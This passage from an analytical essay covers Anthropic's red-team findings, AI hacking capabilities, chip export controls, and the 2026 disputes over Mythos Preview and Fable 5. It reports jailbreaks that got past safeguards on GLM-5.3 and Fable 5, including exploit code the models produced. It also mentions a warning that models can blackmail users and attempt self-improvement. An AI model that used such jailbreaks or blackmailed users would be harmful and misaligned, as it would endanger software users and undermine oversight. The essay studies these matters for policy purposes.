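Six months after the hearing, attackers had a much better alternative to Claude. On June 16, 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. CAISI found its hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion about hacking. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10.

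CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model would help build exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. It seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. But CAISI noted that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards anyway, and no company can ban their accounts.

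Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained it specifically to find security flaws. Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came behind both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks. Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks.

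The red team then tested GLM-5.3 itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model was strong at building complete exploits without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic filed the post under both "Frontier Red Team" and "Policy". Of the team's published work, this post bears most directly on Graham's warning because it tests a capable Chinese model that Anthropic cannot monitor.

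An outside test suggests that GLM-5.3 was still some way behind the leading models. The security firm Irregular ran it through 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

Supporters of strict controls can argue that Graham's warning is coming true and that the gap would be even smaller without the controls. Chhabra had already made this argument, saying that the question was where the United States would be without the controls, not whether they had been perfect. A lead of a few months also has practical value. Fasano and colleagues wrote that trusted defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models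 reached attackers.

Others concluded that trying to deny access no longer works. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that governments can no longer confine powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, wanted to help defenders adopt AI faster, even if attackers sometimes got hold of the best closed models too. Both were writing about access to models, and their reasoning applies only partly to chips, because chip controls could still slow the next generation of Chinese models after the current one has spread.

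How Z.ai caught up is also disputed. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, meaning that Z.ai trained it to imitate those models. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). If Graphistry is right, a developer can partly make up for a chip shortage by copying other models, and Anthropic's proposals on access to models matter more than its proposals on hardware.

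The 2026 results weaken Graham's argument about visibility more than they weaken the general case for controls. He had argued that the United States would keep Anthropic's visibility into Chinese attackers if it maintained strict chip controls. But attackers gained a serious alternative while Chinese models were still months behind, so holding the lead was not enough to preserve that visibility. The results are weak evidence about whether the controls slowed China, because a model's score on a hacking test can't be used to determine which chips trained it, and the US government had already loosened the rules by the time of the results.

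### The charge of regulatory capture

Nvidia made a more serious accusation in its reply about tall tales, saying that America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Huang later made a similar charge against Amodei. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", referring mainly to its support for state AI laws.

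Amodei answered Sacks in a public statement listing where the company agreed with the administration. He wrote that Anthropic had supported an exemption for smaller companies in California's AI safety law, and that it had no reason to harm startups because they are among its most important customers. On China, Anthropic mainly responds that its restrictions cost it money. Chhabra told the Senate that the ban on Chinese-owned companies put national security ahead of near-term profit.

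Anthropic has a stake in the chip rules. In its April 2025 comment, it wrote that a shortage of chips was limiting American labs and that there would not be enough to build large data centers both at home and abroad. Export controls could therefore leave more chips for American buyers, including Anthropic, and also slow its Chinese competitors. Anthropic's argument could still be right, but its stake is a reason to want evidence about the controls from organizations that neither buy nor sell the chips. CAISI and AISI have started to supply some.

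### Decisions on chip sales

The Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025, that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying. Anthropic had asked the department to keep the rule in force while it considered changes. The department said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Its decision also removed the 1,700-chip threshold that Anthropic had wanted to lower.

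The government restricted H20 sales to China, as Anthropic wanted, for about three months. It began requiring licenses in April 2025, and Anthropic applauded. In July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* states that strict export controls "remain crucial". Clark told Congress in September that the H20 was about 20% better at running models than the H100, which the government still restricted.

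President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved customers in China, with the government taking 25% of the proceeds. Chhabra had advised against this six days earlier. At the House Committee on Homeland Security hearing the following week, Representative Shri Thanedar called the decision "extremely shocking". Magaziner, also a Democrat, asked whether any of the four witnesses wanted to defend it, and none did. Graham repeated his concern about Chinese access to computing power but did not criticize the president. Andy Ogles, the Republican who chaired the hearing, said a pause was needed on chips to decide what to share and what to hold back, but that the hearing was probably not the setting for that conversation.

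In January 2026, the Commerce Department put the new policy into its regulations. It previously presumed it would refuse applications to sell chips like the H200 to China, but now reviews them case by case.

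## The 2026 disputes over Mythos and Fable

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Because of these findings, the company did not plan to release the model to the general public. It then took the findings to the federal government. In March 2025, by contrast, it had based its policy arguments on tests of a model that it said was still well short of dangerous.

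### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had spent several weeks using the model to look for flaws unknown to the software's developers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports thousands of them, many critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without catching the flaw.

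The Frontier Red Team published technical details of some flaws that developers had already fixed. For many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let outsiders confirm later that the team had the details in April. Withholding the details protects users until a fix is ready, but it meant that outsiders could not at first verify much of the count.

The team had few useful scores to offer in April. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that no public test of exploit-writing had been hard enough for the model. By late May, the team had results from two new academic tests and an updated version of its own test.

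| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome | Ran its own code on 21 | No other model managed one in the standard setup |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 898 known flaws in widely used software, with two hours for each | 157 successes with the intended flaw | 15 for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| SCONE-bench | Find and exploit flaws in 12 smart contracts, programs that hold cryptocurrency | $35 million in simulated thefts | About $20 million for the next-best model |

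Anthropic ran its own models on all three tests, and the ExploitBench researchers then verified its results. In the two academic tests, the model started from a flaw that someone else had already found, so the scores measure skill at exploiting flaws, not finding them. The ExploitGym runs also had some standard security defenses switched off. Even so, details of the setup are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap over a model released only a few months earlier.

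Cheng and colleagues wrote that this skill was one of the main reasons for the limited release. They expected models at the same level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. It gave access to the model to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Nvidia, which had accused Anthropic of telling tall tales about chip smuggling. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Participants would have to pay once the credits ran out, so the project was also a way to sell the model to a restricted group of customers.

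In the same announcement, Anthropic argued that the new hacking skills made it more important for the United States and its allies to stay well ahead in AI. The red team's results are a good reason to give defenders early access, so that developers can fix flaws before attackers find them. The results are much less useful for deciding how to keep a lead, and on that question Anthropic had relied mainly on its case for chip controls.

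### Briefings in Congress

In May, Graham led a closed briefing for the House Homeland Security Committee with Josh Tilstra of Anthropic's national security policy staff. The red team had moved to the Anthropic Institute two months earlier, but Graham, its head, was still presenting evidence to lawmakers alongside a policy official. According to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*, the session included a live demonstration of the model finding software flaws. The committee had recently held another closed briefing with Anthropic and OpenAI.

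One attendee said members of both parties focused on preserving the American advantage in AI, which "basically came down to preserving our edge on compute power". Members also asked whether federal agencies were using Mythos, where the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) stood, and what effect the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation was having. CISA, which helps protect civilian networks, reportedly did not use the model, while the National Security Agency (NSA) did. The Pentagon said it was using Mythos to look for flaws despite its own blacklist.

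A committee aide concluded from the demonstration that civilian cyber defenders needed access to the most advanced American models. That conclusion follows fairly directly from watching a model find flaws, but the members' interest in computing power does not. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, and Andy Ogles, the chair of its cybersecurity subcommittee, missed the session. Ogles planned a hearing, and the committee's Democrats asked for a classified briefing.

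The supply chain designation came out of a separate dispute over military use of Claude. The administration imposed it in February, when Amodei would not back down over the possible use of Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. It allows the Pentagon to bar Claude from defense work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). A California judge ruled against the Pentagon in August, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation 2–1 in September. In November, Morse thought the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

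### The June executive order

On June 2, President Trump signed an order that created a formal way for the government to test powerful models before release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking skills. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

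The order covers much of what Anthropic had requested in March 2025, including classified testing. But Anthropic had wanted NIST to develop the evaluations and consult the intelligence agencies, whereas Trump gave the central decision to an intelligence agency and left NIST with a consulting role. The order also deals only with hacking, although biology had been central to Anthropic's original argument.

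Anthropic later wrote that it had worked closely with several government offices for ten weeks as they developed this approach. That account is better evidence of influence than the overlap between Anthropic's 2025 submission and the AI Action Plan, but it comes from Anthropic itself, and the company did not identify any provision it had changed.

Trump's order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license for releasing them. But the order did not change existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

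### The directive of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

On the evening of June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client advisory *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national-security reasons, and reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued the directive.

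Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter did not give details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

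Officials had some reason to worry about a broad failure of the safeguards. The model had the skills that the red team had described three weeks earlier, and only the safeguards kept anyone with an account from using them. Anthropic said that no broad failure had occurred. It called the jailbreak narrow and said testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal one, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

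Anthropic also tested other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company did not name the team that ran these tests.

This is a strong reply to the specific findings in Amazon's report. If an attacker could get the same output from a model already on the market, the jailbreak gave them very little extra help. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, so it cannot rule out that the same technique would have unlocked something worse. On that point, Anthropic relied on CAISI and on its own view that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

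Anthropic's June 12 statement described a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor flaws that were already known. Only its later statement mentioned the exploit code. The omission mattered, even if this example turned out to be easy, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview over its ability to write exploits.

### Restoration and a scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

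The company argued that the dispute had been so hard to settle partly because nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and it hoped governments would use the same terms. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale with five levels, from informational to critical. The score depends on four things:

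- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
- how many different kinds of attack it works for;
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily someone could find or obtain it.

If the first score is zero, the jailbreak goes straight to the lowest level. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell first would have been serious at the time, but it would score zero now because every scanner detects the flaw.

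That jailbreak would probably also score zero by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, so a government that adopted the scale would be accepting much of the company's side of the argument. The underlying idea is still reasonable and is the same one behind the red team's uplift trials. But as freely available models get better at hacking, the same jailbreak will score lower, even though attackers as a group have become more dangerous.

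### From testing to blocking releases

In March 2025, Anthropic had asked for government capacity to test models, but not for a power to stop their release. In its June 12, 2026 statement objecting to the directive, Anthropic wrote that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments". It wanted a statute to set a transparent, fair and clear process "grounded in technical facts". On June 30, it added that the rules should apply equally to all frontier developers.

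The new position is fairly consistent with the old one. Anthropic had accepted in 2025 that evidence of critical risks would justify compulsory testing, and by April 2026 it considered one of its own models too dangerous for general release. But a power to block goes further than a duty to test, because someone has to decide how much risk is too much, and they can't determine that from a score on a hacking test.

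Anthropic also had a commercial reason to prefer a statute. The directive had taken its newest models off the market while competitors kept selling theirs, and rules that applied equally to all developers would prevent that from happening again. The company argued that if officials responded to every narrow jailbreak this way, no frontier developer could release a new model. This argument is persuasive if, as Anthropic believes, nobody can yet build a model that resists all jailbreaks.

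Anthropic's complaint about export controls was awkward because in 2025 it had urged the Commerce Department to use them vigorously on chips and had proposed limits on exporting the parameters of certain models. But it objected mainly to officials shutting off a commercial service without written reasons, which it had not proposed.

Until Congress acted, Anthropic could offer only voluntary commitments. It promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and significant computing power. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks.

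### Are the warnings hype?

*Security expert* (Crilly, 2026), a Washington Examiner article published the day Fable 5 returned, reported the charge that Anthropic's warnings about its own models were "pure hype" and that the company was positioning itself against its rivals as the only one people could really trust. Anthropic had spent April warning about Mythos, then spent June arguing that what Amazon obtained from Fable 5 was unremarkable. Those claims are compatible if the jailbreak reached only routine abilities, but it is easy to see why some people were suspicious.

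Outside tests are the best way to check Anthropic's findings. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

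AISI later tested a newer version of the model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the first network in 3 of 10. The networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended organizations once it was inside their networks, but AISI could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

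Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the disagreement arose because Mythos Preview had two versions, and the earlier one was close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic ran some of the tests that contributed most to the jump, so the index is not wholly independent of the company, but AISI's results support the same conclusion.

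The evidence of a leap in finding flaws is weaker. At 21 major organizations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, heavily checked software that several AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and produced four false positives. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

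The charge of "pure hype" is therefore wrong about the danger that mattered most to the red team, the ability to turn flaws into working attacks. The critics have a better case against the most widely quoted claim, that the model found thousands of flaws, because a large count partly reflects how much Anthropic and its partners searched, as well as how good the model is. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in fewer false positives and better judgment of which flaws were serious. Those improvements are less dramatic than the headline number, but they save defenders time.

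### Advocacy from July to December

In July, Graham, the head of the red team, called for industry-wide safety standards and testing. Revell reported his warnings that models can hack systems, blackmail users and attempt to improve themselves. Graham was making a policy request, not presenting a new finding. Of those three dangers, the Mythos measurements are relevant only to hacking.

In September, Anthropic's red team published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which reports tests of skills that armies and intelligence agencies use. When the team asked models to locate ordinary photographs, Mythos Preview's median error was 37 kilometers. In an earlier study, the best players of the online game GeoGuessr had a median error of 151 kilometers, although they worked from street-level imagery and could look around the scene.

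The team also had models write guidance software for a simulated drone. Claude Opus 5's software hit a parked, brightly colored vehicle on 80% of launches but hit its target on only 20% across all nine settings, and no model was reliable in the hardest ones. Software from the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 hit its target on 1.6% of launches overall, though the model did about as well as Claude Sonnet 5 at identifying where photographs were taken. Nobody flew a real drone, so the results are better evidence of how models compare than of how a weapon would perform.

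Anthropic used the study to justify new classifiers that block such misuse on its platform, but made no specific request to the government alongside it. The Threat Intelligence team produced a companion report on real cases of misuse.

In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its latest model by six weeks and limit its use by employees. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports his explanation that the classifiers meant to catch misuse were not yet good enough for a more capable model. Johnson does not credit the red team with that finding. Amodei combined the announcement with a policy request, for legislation that could empower a federal center to decide when developers must pause training. (Johnson calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

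This went beyond Anthropic's position in June, because a government that can pause training can intervene before a model is finished. Amodei preferred such pauses to limits on computing power for AI research because pauses would reward companies for building safer technology. The delay gives his request some credibility, since Anthropic accepted a burden itself before asking for rules that would burden its rivals.

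On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing the capabilities of unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The findings are not clearly Frontier Red Team work, because the joint statement credits "researchers" without naming a team.

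The policy part of the statement supports the government's earlier request that everyone move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods that use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the administration, Anthropic and OpenAI coordinated their statements after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. The two companies moved up the switch for their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.
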